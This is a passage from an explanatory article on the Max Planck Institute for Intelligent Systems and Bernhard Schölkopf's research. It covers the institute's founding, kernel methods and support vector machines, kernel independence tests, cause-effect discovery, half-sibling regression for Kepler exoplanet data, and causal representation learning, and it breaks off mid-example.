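# The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Bernhard Schölkopf's research programme

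## What is the institute, and how did it come about?

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) is a German research institute for artificial intelligence and robotics, with sites in Stuttgart and nearby Tübingen. The computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf has been one of its directors since it took its present form in 2011. He is known for kernel methods, a family of learning techniques that use measures of similarity between data points, and for later work that brings cause and effect into machine learning.

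The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) belongs to the Max Planck Society, which runs some 84 institutes for basic research outside the universities, mostly on public money. According to MPI-IS, the society's principle is to let leading researchers define their own topics. In practice, a director gets a department and decides what it studies. An institute's subject therefore depends heavily on its directors, and a new set of directors can change it altogether. This is how a metals laboratory in Stuttgart became a centre for machine learning.

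The two sites roughly divide the field between them. Researchers in Stuttgart work on the physical side, which includes materials for robots, the sense of touch, soft robots and machines inspired by biology. Those in Tübingen work on theory and computation, which covers machine learning, computer vision, control and the effects of AI on society.

### From metals research to machine learning

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) grew out of the Max Planck Institute for Metals Research, which dated from 1921. By January 2009, four of the older institute's director posts were vacant and its survival was in doubt, according to *New name, new orientation*, a history MPI-IS compiled for its 2021 anniversary. That month the acting director, Joachim Spatz, met Schölkopf at a symposium on autonomous systems in Tübingen. Schölkopf had run the Empirical Inference department at the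 Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics since 2001. Researchers there study perception, action and learning from a biological perspective.

The two of them and other specialists began to discuss a new institute, at first only for Stuttgart. In the spring Stefan Schaal of the University of Southern California and Michael J. Black of Brown University joined the talks, and the plan grew to two sites. Negotiations with the Max Planck Society, both local universities and the state government of Baden-Württemberg lasted through the summer of 2009, and the scientific, organisational and financial details took until 2011 to settle.

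The state cabinet approved more than 41 million euros in funding on 15 February 2011. Stuttgart could mostly use its existing buildings, but Tübingen needed a new one, which opened in 2017. On 17 February 2011, the Max Planck Society's *New research emphasis "Intelligent Systems"* (2011) made the plan public, with four departments for each site. The metals institute took its new name on 18 March 2011.

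MPI-IS is the metals institute with a new name, a new focus and a second site. It is not an offshoot of Biological Cybernetics, although Schölkopf's career might suggest that. Two departments continued from the old institute, Gisela Schütz's (magnetic systems) and Siegfried Dietrich's (the theory of condensed matter). Schölkopf's department came from outside. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Empirical Inference* records that it moved to the new institute at the founding.

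Accounts differ on who the founding directors were. The Max Planck Society's announcement named Schölkopf, Spatz and Black, and promised further appointments. The anniversary history associates the new direction with Schölkopf for machine learning, Black for computer vision and Schaal for robotics. Spatz, who had initiated the change, was by then preparing to leave for the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg. The second list better reflects who shaped the research.

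Schölkopf was the youngest director on the board of the Institute for Biological Cybernetics, and his colleagues let him leave knowing that this could cause difficulties because of the board's age structure. Presumably they expected several directors to retire close together, with no younger director to bridge the gap. Biological Cybernetics survived as a separate institute and later took a new direction under Peter Dayan, who works on both AI and neuroscience.

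### Departments, groups and students

MPI-IS went on recruiting, largely from the United States. Metin Sitti came from Carnegie Mellon in 2014, Katherine J. Kuchenbecker from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017, Christoph Keplinger from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2020 and Moritz Hardt from Berkeley in 2021. The departments of Schütz and Dietrich no longer appear among the current ones, so nothing of the metals institute's research survives at departmental level. In spring 2026 the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems listed six departments:

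| Department | Site | Director | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Inference | Tübingen | Schölkopf | Machine learning and causal inference |
| Perceiving Systems | Tübingen | Black (now emeritus) | Computer vision, digital humans |
| Social Foundations of Computation | Tübingen | Hardt | Machine learning in society |
| Haptic Intelligence | Stuttgart | Kuchenbecker | The sense of touch in people and robots |
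| Robotic Materials | Stuttgart | Keplinger | Materials for soft robots |
| Physical Intelligence | Stuttgart | Keplinger (founded by Sitti) | Very small robots |

The institute has six departments but four active directors: Schölkopf, Hardt, Kuchenbecker and Keplinger. Keplinger heads two departments, and Black has become emeritus and a vice president at the American games company Epic Games, as Cyber Valley's *Prof. Michael J. Black* states. Epic announced in February 2026 that it was buying Meshcapade, which Black had co-founded as a start-up from the institute. The directors run the institute jointly and choose a managing director from among themselves, currently Keplinger.

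Outsiders also have a say, through two boards. A scientific advisory board of foreign and German researchers regularly evaluates the work. A board of trustees is meant to maintain ties with society and industry. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Management & Boards* lists local figures among the trustees, including the lord mayors of both cities, the heads of both universities and an executive of the carmaker Porsche.

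Hardt's department is the one most directly concerned with AI's social effects. Its researchers study how the use of machine learning distributes resources and opportunity in a society, and they build computational tools that people can use to evaluate algorithmic systems and, if necessary, contest them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Scientific foundations for machine learning in the social world* states that the department's ultimate goal is for AI to play a positive role in society. When Hardt was appointed, idw's *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research* (2021) described the department as extending the institute's technical strengths towards a social view of computer science. The department was a late addition to the institute, whose 2011 founding plan covered perception, learning and action.

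The institute also has 18 independent research groups and two further Max Planck Research Groups, which sit below the departments. The independent groups give younger scientists their own teams for a limited term, typically five years. Several study the risks or social aspects of AI, including AI Safety and Alignment, Algorithms and Society, and Sahar Abdelnabi's group on cooperative machine intelligence. Others study legged movement, robotic composites or the mathematics of optimisation.

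About 600 people work at the two sites, including technical and administrative staff. In 2021 almost half of the scientists were working towards a doctorate. Most doctoral students are in one of four joint programmes. The institute has run the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems with the Swiss university ETH Zurich since 2015. The International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems, a joint venture with the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, followed in 2017. The other two are the doctoral programme of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, and the Max Planck Artificial Intelligence Network. The latter opened for applications in September 2025 and has supervisors from across the Max Planck Society.

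### Cyber Valley and the ELLIS Institute

Cyber Valley is often mentioned in connection with MPI-IS but is not part of it. It is a research network in the Stuttgart and Tübingen region, founded in December 2016, with the institute's two sites at its core. The other founding partners were the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, the state of Baden-Württemberg, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft (a German organisation for applied research) and seven companies: Amazon, BMW, Bosch, Daimler, IAV, Porsche and ZF. The first round of funding paid for ten new research groups, ten university chairs and the research school of 2017. Cyber Valley also supports start-ups, which a basic-research institute would not do on this scale by itself.

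The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is newer and smaller. Schölkopf and other European researchers founded the ELLIS network (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems) in 2018, and the institute opened in July 2023 with Schölkopf as scientific director. Its main funding is a private endowment of 100 million euros from the Hector Foundation. When the ELLIS Institute's first four principal investigators were announced, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems said the target was up to 15.

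The two institutes are formally separate, but their daily work overlaps. They share a director and group leaders. Abdelnabi, for example, joined the ELLIS Institute in October 2025 and also leads a group at MPI-IS. Two months later, the ELLIS Institute became an associated partner of the doctoral centre with ETH Zurich, according to MPI-IS's *Aktuelles & Auszeichnungen*. The arrangement lets Tübingen add private money and new posts to what the Max Planck Society funds, and it gives the shared director considerable influence over the local field.

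### Schölkopf's career

Schölkopf was born in Stuttgart in 1968. He took a master's degree in mathematics in London, a diploma in physics in Tübingen and, in 1997, a doctorate in computer science at the Technical University of Berlin, which won the prize for the best German dissertation in the subject. He then worked briefly at a national research centre in Berlin, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge and at Biowulf Technologies, a biotech start-up in New York, before the Max Planck Society made him a director in 2001. Schölkopf's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) gives these dates and also lists an affiliated professorship at ETH Zurich since 2019, a part-time post at Amazon from 2017 to 2023 and the presidency of ELLIS until 2024. His prizes include the Leibniz Prize (2018), the BBVA Frontiers of Knowledge Award (2020, with Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik) and the Allen Newell Award (2022, with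 Stuart Russell). In February 2026 he joined the United Nations' new 40-member scientific panel on AI, and in May, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Bernhard Schölkopf Elected Fellow of the Royal Society* (2026), he was elected to Britain's national academy of sciences. In November he was elected to the Orden Pour le mérite, a German order of about 80 scientists and artists. Knauth (2026), in *Autor Ransmayr wird Mitglied im Orden Pour le mérite*, describes this as one of the country's highest honours for scientists and artists, and writes that the new members should receive their insignia on 30 May 2027.

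### Learning, correlation and cause

The name of Schölkopf's department, Empirical Inference, means drawing conclusions from data. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Empirical Inference* distinguishes between estimating regularities that carry over to new data from the same source and inferring causal structure, which also allows predictions about the effects of interventions. For example, the correlation between barometer readings and weather is enough to forecast rain, but predicting that moving the needle won't change the weather requires causal knowledge. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, argue that some of the hard open problems of machine learning are fundamentally problems of inferring causal structure.

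Suppose a family writes down the barometer reading every morning and, every evening, whether it rained. After a year they have 365 pairs, and a learning algorithm can search for a rule that turns a reading into a forecast, such as "rain if the needle is below 1005". This is called *learning from examples*, and it doesn't require anyone to program in meteorology. The rule is judged by how well it predicts rain on days outside those 365.

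Such a rule comes with a guarantee only under the *i.i.d. assumption* (short for "independent and identically distributed") that past and future data are independent draws from the same distribution. Now the family moves to a house 300 metres further up the hill. Air pressure falls with height, so the needle sits lower in all weather, and the old rule forecasts rain nearly every day.

The pressure of a passing weather system moves the barometer's needle and also helps to bring rain. Low readings and rain go together because they share this common cause, but the barometer does not make it rain. This is the difference between *correlation and causation*. It doesn't matter for a forecast at the old house, because the correlation is good enough.

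An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of only observing it. If someone pushes the barometer needle up to 1030 by hand, it rains exactly as often as before, although a reading of 1030 in the notebook almost always meant a dry day. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(rain | reading = 1030) is small, while P(rain | do(reading = 1030)) equals P(rain). Schölkopf acknowledges Pearl's influence on his thinking in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019). The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Interactive Learning Group* gives recommender systems and medical applications as examples where software already intervenes in this way, and so leaves the i.i.d. setting.

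A *structural causal model* puts the causes into equations, one for each variable, and each equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term N. For the barometer there are three:

- pressure := N₁
- reading := f(pressure, N₂)
- rain := g(pressure, N₃)

We can model the push on the needle by replacing the second equation with "reading := 1030" and keeping the other two. The reading does not appear in the equation for rain, so the chance of rain does not change. The original model also reproduces the correlation in the notebook, so the same three equations can be used both to forecast and to work out what an action would do. The 365 pairs alone are not enough to work out the effect of an action, because they could look exactly the same if the needle controlled the rain.

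## How do kernel methods work, and how did they lead to the study of cause and effect?

Schölkopf worked on prediction before he turned to cause and effect, and in that earlier work he helped develop methods that use kernels. One of them, a test of whether two quantities are independent, later became a tool for guessing which of two variables is the cause.

### The kernel trick

The simplest learning algorithms separate two classes of points with a straight line, or with a flat surface if each point has more than two measurements. Real data often need a curved boundary. An algorithm can handle such data by computing new features from the measurements and looking for a flat surface among those. Suppose one class lies inside the circle x₁² + x₂² = 7 and the other outside it. No straight line separates them. But if we replace each point (x₁, x₂) with the three features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), the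 plane where the first and third features add up to 7 separates the classes.

The drawback is that the number of features grows very fast. A kernel makes it unnecessary to compute them. Take x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1). The long way to compare the two points is to write out their features and take the inner product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

- features of x: (1, 2√2, 4)
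- features of z: (9, 3√2, 1)
- inner product: 9 + 12 + 4 = 25

The short way is to take the inner product of the original points, 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, and square it, which also gives 25. The two methods always agree, because (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² multiplies out to x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂². So k(x, z) = (x·z)² is a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two data points and equals an inner product in some feature space. With the *kernel trick*, an algorithm that needs only inner products can use the kernel without computing the features.

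With only two measurements, a kernel saves little computation. But a scanned digit of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 measurements, and there are about 3 × 10²⁰ different products of nine of them. The kernel (x·z)⁹ takes all of them into account using 784 multiplications, a sum and a ninth power. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), corresponds to infinitely many features. For the two points above, with σ = 1, its value is about 0.08.

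*Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives the exact condition that a similarity measure k must meet to be a kernel. The sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must never be negative, whatever the points xᵢ and the numbers cᵢ. Early users applied kernels only to lists of numbers, until Schölkopf observed that the points could be anything. Others then designed kernels for texts and DNA sequences, for example by counting the substrings that two sequences share.

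### Support vector machines

Many flat surfaces can usually separate the two classes of training examples. A *support vector machine* (SVM) chooses the one with the widest margin, meaning the widest empty strip between the classes. The surface has the equation w·Φ(x) + b = 0, where Φ(x) stands for the features of x, and each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1 for its class. The SVM finds the shortest vector w for which yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 holds for every example. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the shortest w gives the widest strip. This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck in a merely local optimum.

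Only the examples at the edge of the strip determine where the surface lies. These are the *support vectors*, and anyone could delete the other examples without changing the result. The SVM classifies a new point u by the sign of

f(u) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, u) + b,

a weighted sum of the similarities between u and the support vectors. The two points from before are enough for a tiny example. Put x in class −1 and z in class +1 and use the squared kernel, so that k(x, x) = 25, k(z, z) = 100 and k(x, z) = 25. The widest strip then gives f(u) = (2/75)·[(z·u)² − (x·u)²] − 1, which is −1 at x and +1 at z, as it should be. For a new point u = (2, 2), the inner products are 8 with z and 6 with x, and f(u) = (2/75)·(64 − 36) − 1 ≈ −0.25. The new point goes into the class of x.

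With 10²⁰ features, some surface will fit any labelling of the training data, even a random one, so a good fit alone is no evidence that the surface will classify new data correctly. Straight lines in a plane can split three well-placed points in every possible way, but never four. In d dimensions the limit is d + 1 points, and no data set has anywhere near 10²⁰ points. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that requiring a wide margin between the classes can reduce the effective freedom to fit labels far below the number of dimensions. The resulting guarantees still need the i.i.d. assumption.

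Vladimir Vapnik and his collaborators, not Schölkopf, developed the core of the SVM. Vapnik developed a linear forerunner in the 1960s. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik added kernels, and Hofmann and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had built a nonlinear learning algorithm in this way. In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik adapted the method to overlapping classes by letting some examples fall inside the strip or on the wrong side, with a penalty for each violation.

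Schölkopf went to Bell Labs in the United States on a scholarship, and Vapnik became his doctoral supervisor. *The Computing Tricks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Körber Foundation's profile of him for a prize he won in 2019, credits him with helping Vapnik make SVMs ready for use. That seems a fair description of the early work, although some of his additions went further.

### What Schölkopf added

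The first addition extended the kernel trick from one classifier to other algorithms. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds the directions in which data vary most. Schölkopf, Alexander Smola and Klaus-Robert Müller noticed that it needs only inner products, and in 1998 they published *kernel PCA*, which replaces these with kernel values. It centres the table of kernel values between all pairs of examples and takes its leading eigenvectors, which describe curved directions in the original data. They also pointed out that the same substitution works for any algorithm that uses the data only through inner products. Hofmann and colleagues, two of whom had worked on kernel PCA, call this obvious in retrospect.

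A second result explains why the recipe is practical. Each kernel comes with a space of functions, often an infinite-dimensional one, and learning means searching that space for the best function f. The *representer theorem* covers every search that minimises

loss(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + Ω(‖f‖),

where the loss depends on f only through its values at the n training points, and Ω is any strictly increasing penalty on the size of f. Every solution then has the form f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), with one term for each training point. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba had proved a version for particular losses around 1970. Schölkopf, Ralf Herbrich and Smola generalised it in 2001 to arbitrary losses and penalties.

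The proof splits f into a part built from the functions k(xᵢ, ·) and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training point, so it cannot reduce the loss, but it makes f larger and so raises the penalty. The best f therefore has no remainder. This reduces a search through infinitely many dimensions to a search for n numbers, and it holds for regression, ranking and many other tasks as well as classification.

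Schölkopf also worked on building prior knowledge about a task into SVMs. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 if it moves one pixel to the left, but standard kernels do not account for this. In *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996) proposed training an SVM once, shifting its support vectors slightly to create "virtual" examples, and training again with these included. Shifting only the support vectors keeps the number of added examples small, and they are the only examples that determine the boundary. SVMs were also much slower than neural networks at classifying new images. Burges and Schölkopf combined the virtual examples with a method for using fewer terms in the sum of kernels. The resulting classifier was 22 times faster than the original and had an error rate of 1.1%.

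Kernel methods reached their high point on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits that was then the standard benchmark. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Schölkopf used a ninth-degree polynomial kernel and virtual examples, made by shifting training images by up to two pixels, to reach an error rate of 0.56%, or 56 wrong digits in 10,000. This was the lowest error reported until then. One estimate of the human error rate is about 0.2%.

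### Why neural networks overtook kernels

Around 2000, kernel methods were so dominant that the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. But the MNIST record lasted only about a year. In 2003, researchers at Microsoft reduced the error to 0.4% with a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. The field more generally turned to neural networks in 2012, when a deep network trained on about 1.2 million photographs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a large margin.

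Schölkopf and von Kügelgen attribute the recent successes of machine learning to large data sets, models with very many adjustable parameters, and fast computers. Standard kernel methods were hard to use on large data sets because they compare every training example with every other, which for 1.2 million images means a table of 1.4 trillion numbers. Approximations help, but the sum used to classify a new image also takes longer to compute the more terms it contains.

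The choice of features probably mattered at least as much. Choosing a kernel fixes the features before learning starts, whereas a deep network learns its features from the data. Hofmann and colleagues had already described this weakness in 2008. If the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, a Gaussian or polynomial kernel gives exactly the same values as before, so it makes no use of the relationship between neighbouring pixels. Researchers did design kernels that take account of neighbourhoods, but they had to do it by hand for each kind of data.

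SVMs could still be used on some very large datasets. Schölkopf told the Körber Foundation that an SVM which looks for biologically important segments of DNA is imprecise with a few thousand examples and much better with 10 to 15 million. The Max Planck Society's *Körber Prize 2019 for Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019) still listed medical imaging, semiconductor manufacture and search engines among the uses of SVMs and related methods. Kernels are also still used in statistical tests of whether two things are related. Causal discovery, the search for causal relations in data, is one field that uses such tests. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) compares its results with those of a method that relies on a kernel test.

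### A kernel test of independence

Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Ordinary correlation is a poor test of independence because it detects only straight-line relations. For example, if x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y = x², the correlation is zero, even though x completely determines y.

In 2005 Arthur Gretton, Schölkopf and colleagues published a test that does not have this blind spot, the *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC). For N pairs of measurements it works as follows:

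1. Compute a table K of kernel values between all the x-measurements, and a second table L for the y-measurements.
2. Centre both tables, so that every row and column adds up to zero.
3. Multiply the tables entry by entry, add everything up and divide by (N − 1)².

HSIC is large if measurements that are similar in x also tend to be similar in y. It is the squared distance, in feature space, between the actual joint distribution of x and y and the one they would have if they were independent. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, this distance is zero exactly when x and y are independent, so HSIC can detect any form of dependence. With limited data, the test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as large if x and y were independent.

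### From dependence to direction

HSIC has the same value when x and y are swapped, so it can't by itself show which is the cause. To work that out, researchers have to assume something about how causes produce effects.

In *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (2008), Hoyer, Janzing, Schölkopf and two colleagues assumed that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. This *additive noise model* is a restricted kind of structural causal model.

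A simple example shows why the assumption helps. Let the cause X lie anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability, and let the effect be Y = X + N, with noise N between −1 and 1. For any value of X, the possible values of Y span a range of 2. But the range of possible X values depends on Y. If Y is 5, X can be anything from 4 to 6, but if Y is 10.5, X must lie between 9.5 and 10. The backward model, which writes X as a function of Y plus noise, therefore fails because the noise depends on Y.

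This example has a straight-line relation and noise that is not normally distributed, a case that other researchers had already solved. Hoyer and colleagues showed that curved relations usually reveal the direction too. They proved that, for a given function and noise distribution, the distributions of X that also allow a backward model form a family with at most three free parameters, whereas the space of all possible distributions has infinitely many dimensions. The theorem requires smooth densities that are nowhere zero. The best-known exception is a straight-line relation with normally distributed cause and noise, where both directions fit equally well. Many standard statistical models assume this case.

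The method fits a curve that predicts y from x, takes the residuals (the differences between the measured and predicted values), and uses HSIC to test whether they are independent of x. It then repeats these steps with x and y swapped. If the residuals are independent of the input in only one direction, that input is the likely cause.

Hoyer and colleagues tried this on the altitude and average yearly temperature of 349 German weather stations. Altitude is clearly the cause, since moving a station up a mountain would make it colder, while heating it would not lift it. The p-value was 0.017 with altitude as the cause and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ with temperature as the cause, which strongly favours the correct direction. But in their simulations the researchers had rejected any model with a p-value below 0.02. By that standard the model with altitude as the cause would also have failed, so the additive noise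 model is at best an approximation here.

The test also gave the right direction in two other examples. It did not reject the duration of an eruption of the Old Faithful geyser as a cause of the waiting time until the next one (p = 0.5), but it rejected the reverse. When Hoyer and colleagues instead paired each waiting time with the eruption after it, the test rejected both directions. In the second example, the test did not reject the age of abalone, a shellfish, as a cause of shell length.

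### The Tübingen cause-effect pairs

Three examples with obvious answers show only that the idea can work. For a broader test, Mooij, Peters, Schölkopf and colleagues presented the *Tübingen cause-effect pairs* in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014). The collection contains 100 pairs of variables from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. For each pair, the researchers argued from background knowledge which variable was the cause, and they published their reasons.

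They used the 95 pairs in which both variables were single numbers. Some pairs were closely related; for instance, the abalone data paired age with each of several measures of weight. To avoid counting nearly the same evidence several times, they gave each data set a total weight of one, however many pairs it supplied. They required each method to output a direction for every pair. The additive noise method output the direction in which the residuals depended less on the input.

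The original method of Hoyer and colleagues was right in 63% of cases, with an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, where guessing would give 50%. Its confidence was also somewhat informative, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of its answers. It was still among the best of the 37 methods tested, after several years of attempts to improve on it. A rival approach that earlier papers had reported to be right about 80% of the time did much worse on the larger collection.

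Mooij and colleagues did not consider any of these results statistically significant. They estimated that, after allowing for the number of methods they had tried, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independently weighted pairs to be significant, and they had the equivalent of 37. They also proved that a version of the method finds the right direction given enough data, but only if an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction.

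For the method, Mooij and colleagues assumed additive noise, no common cause, no feedback between the variables and no selection bias. They illustrated selection bias with a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Among those cars, a broken starter is more likely if the battery is full, although the battery and starter don't affect each other.

The assumption about common causes is the most troublesome in practice. A method that must name either the barometer or the rain as the cause of the other will be wrong whichever it picks. The 2008 procedure could at least reject both directions. Some pairs in the Tübingen benchmark may also have a hidden common cause. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) identifies a group of them for which a straight-line model becomes plausible once it includes one. This doesn't prove that a common cause exists,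 since a curved relation might fit those pairs as well.

The collection has since grown to 108 pairs and is still a popular benchmark. In 2025 *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* reported results on 98 of them for a different test, based on how well each direction fits the data. The test was right about 70% of the time when it reached a decision. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 63%, because the 2025 test could leave a pair undecided, but it does not suggest that the problem is nearly solved. All these methods also need variables that somebody has already chosen and measured, such as altitude and temperature from a weather service, so they cannot be applied directly to the pixels from a camera.

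## What is causal representation learning, and has it worked?

Causal representation learning means learning high-level variables, and the causal relations between them, from raw data such as pixels. The cause-effect tests, by contrast, require people to choose the variables first. Schölkopf's interest in it comes from his view of what goes wrong in ordinary machine learning.

### Why trained systems fail when conditions change

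Schölkopf attributes the successes of machine learning to large data sets, large models, fast computers and a fourth factor that people often ignore, which is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) or engineers make them so. For example, DeepMind's game-playing agent stored its experiences and trained on them again in shuffled order, which made a changing stream of data look more like independent draws.

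Outside such conditions, the same methods can fail at tasks that people find trivial. A system that normally recognises cows may miss one on a beach because the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. A related problem is that a web shop's recommender system may suggest a laptop to a customer who is looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are correlated, but people buy the rucksack because they already have the laptop.

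*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) compares three kinds of model. A statistical model is easy to learn from data but holds only while conditions stay the same. Differential equations in physics also predict what an intervention will do, but a person usually has to devise them. Causal models lie in between, and researchers hope to learn them from data with only weak assumptions.

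### Independent mechanisms and sparse changes

If a camera films a farmyard, the picture depends on the daylight and on a lamp, which a sensor usually switches on in the dark. The causal description of daylight and lamp has two parts, P(daylight) and P(lamp | daylight). According to the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, such parts do not inform or influence one another. A change of season does not change how the sensor works, and knowing how often it is dark does not help us work out what the sensor does. The principle applies only to these mechanisms, and the lamp's state still depends strongly on the daylight.

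Now let winter come, so that it is dark 80% of the time instead of 50%:

| | Before | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| P(dark) | 50% | 80% |
| P(lamp on, if dark) | 90% | 90% |
| P(lamp on, if light) | 10% | 10% |
| P(lamp on) | 50% | 74% |
| P(dark, if lamp on) | 90% | 97% |

Only P(dark) changes in the causal description, whereas both parts of the reverse description, P(lamp) and P(daylight | lamp), would have to change. At the level of pixels, almost everything changes. The more general *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of its causal mechanisms. A system that had learned the right mechanisms could then adapt to winter by relearning one of them. The hypothesis does not cover large changes, such as a move to a new yard with a different camera and lamp, which may alter every mechanism together.

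The independence principle produced a testable prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm gets extra inputs without labels. If the input is the cause and the label is the effect, the extra inputs reveal more about P(cause), which should contain no information about P(effect | cause), so they should not help. They can help when the input is the effect, as when the input is an image of a handwritten digit and the label is the digit the writer intended. Schölkopf presented this prediction in 2011, and a later meta-analysis of published benchmark studies supported it. This is decent evidence for the principle, but people had still chosen the variables in these studies.

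### How other stars' light removes a telescope's errors

The best-known application also starts from measured variables. From 2009, NASA's Kepler space telescope monitored about 150,000 stars for four years to detect the slight dip in brightness when a planet passes in front of its star. Seen from far away, the Earth would dim the Sun by less than one part in 10,000, for less than half a day each year. Kepler's measurement errors were often larger than that, mainly because its aim wobbled by about a hundredth of a pixel.

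*Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes* (Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues, 2015) relies on the fact that stars light years apart showed the same trends in their measurements. Such stars can't affect one another, so the instrument had to be a common cause. A hidden common cause spoils the tests of causal direction, but here it helped correct the measurements. The method, *half-sibling regression*, predicts a star's measured brightness from the measurements of other stars and subtracts the prediction.

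Write the measured brightness as Y = Q + f(N), where Q is the star's own signal and N is the state of the instrument. This is an additive noise model again, except that the "noise" Q is now what the astronomers want. The other stars' measurements X depend on N but are independent of Q. A prediction of Y from X can therefore pick up the instrument's contribution but not the planet's. The estimate is

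Q̂ = Y − E[Y | X].

If X determines f(N) exactly, then E[Y | X] = E[Q] + f(N), and subtracting this from Y leaves Q − E[Q], the star's signal up to a constant. Otherwise, the mean squared error equals the average variance left in f(N) once X is known. Using more stars usually reduces this error. Suppose a star's reading drops from 10,000 to 9,950 and the prediction from the other stars is 9,951. The instrument then accounts for 49 of the 50 units, and the remaining unit might be due to a planet roughly the size of the Earth.

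The researchers used 4,000 pixels from about 150 stars of similar brightness, which lay on the same chip as the target but too far away for stray light to reach it. On a sample of 1,000 stars, the method left less noise than Kepler's standard software, which was built using a great deal of astronomical knowledge. It also removed some of the stars' real variation, because two stars can brighten and fade in a similar rhythm by chance. Schölkopf and colleagues did not claim the basic idea was original. Others have since adapted it; *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging* (2022), for instance, applies it to direct images of planets.

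### Which planets it helped to find

By May 2013 two of the four wheels that kept Kepler steady had failed. NASA continued with a mission called K2, in which the pointing errors were much larger. In *A systematic search for transiting planets in the K2 data* (2015), Foreman-Mackey, Montet and colleagues, including Schölkopf, searched 21,703 targets and reported 36 candidate planets around 31 stars.

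The search used a modified form of half-sibling regression. Foreman-Mackey and colleagues warned that subtracting the errors first can also remove part of a planet's dip, so they fitted the dip at the same time as 150 trends shared by many stars. The causal reasoning is the same, but Kepler's standard software already relied on shared trends, so I would not credit causal inference alone for the planets.

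Montet, Morton and colleagues (2015) followed up with *Stellar and Planetary Properties of K2 Campaign 1 Candidates*, in which they confirmed 21 of the candidates as planets, 17 for the first time, and judged six others likely false positives. One of the 21 was K2-18b, which is two to three times as wide as the Earth and orbits its star every 33 days.

In 2019 two teams used Hubble telescope data to report water vapour in the atmosphere of K2-18b. Schölkopf called this the first such discovery for a planet in the habitable zone, where liquid water is possible. Later work has not supported the finding. Methane absorbs light at the same wavelengths as water vapour, and from 2021 several atmospheric models pointed to methane instead. In *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST*, Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues (2025) added four observations from the more powerful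 Webb telescope and found methane and carbon dioxide but no detectable water vapour.

They still concluded that the planet is rich in water, which could be trapped below the layers that Webb can observe. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) finds no strong evidence for a water-rich interior. The 2015 search detected the planet but made no claim about its atmosphere, so none of this counts against it.

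### The formal task

In causal representation learning, the algorithm must learn which quantities matter and how they are connected, both of which the researchers already knew in the Kepler work. Each observation is x = g(z), where x might be a picture with a million pixels and z = (z₁, …, zₙ) is a short list of hidden variables. In the farmyard, these could be the daylight, the brightness of the lamp and the position of a cow. The function g represents the whole process that turns them into a picture. The hidden variables follow an unknown structural causal model. The algorithm is given only x and must recover z and the causal arrows between the hidden variables.

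No algorithm can recover the variables' names or units, because a change in g can compensate for any change in them. *Identifiability* means that the data and the assumptions determine everything else.

### Why pictures alone are not enough

An older line of research, on *disentanglement*, tried to solve a simpler version of the problem, in which the hidden variables are independent of each other. Locatello, Bauer, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even this version can't be solved without further assumptions. The need for such assumptions is the main obstacle to Schölkopf's programme.

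A simple case shows the problem. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

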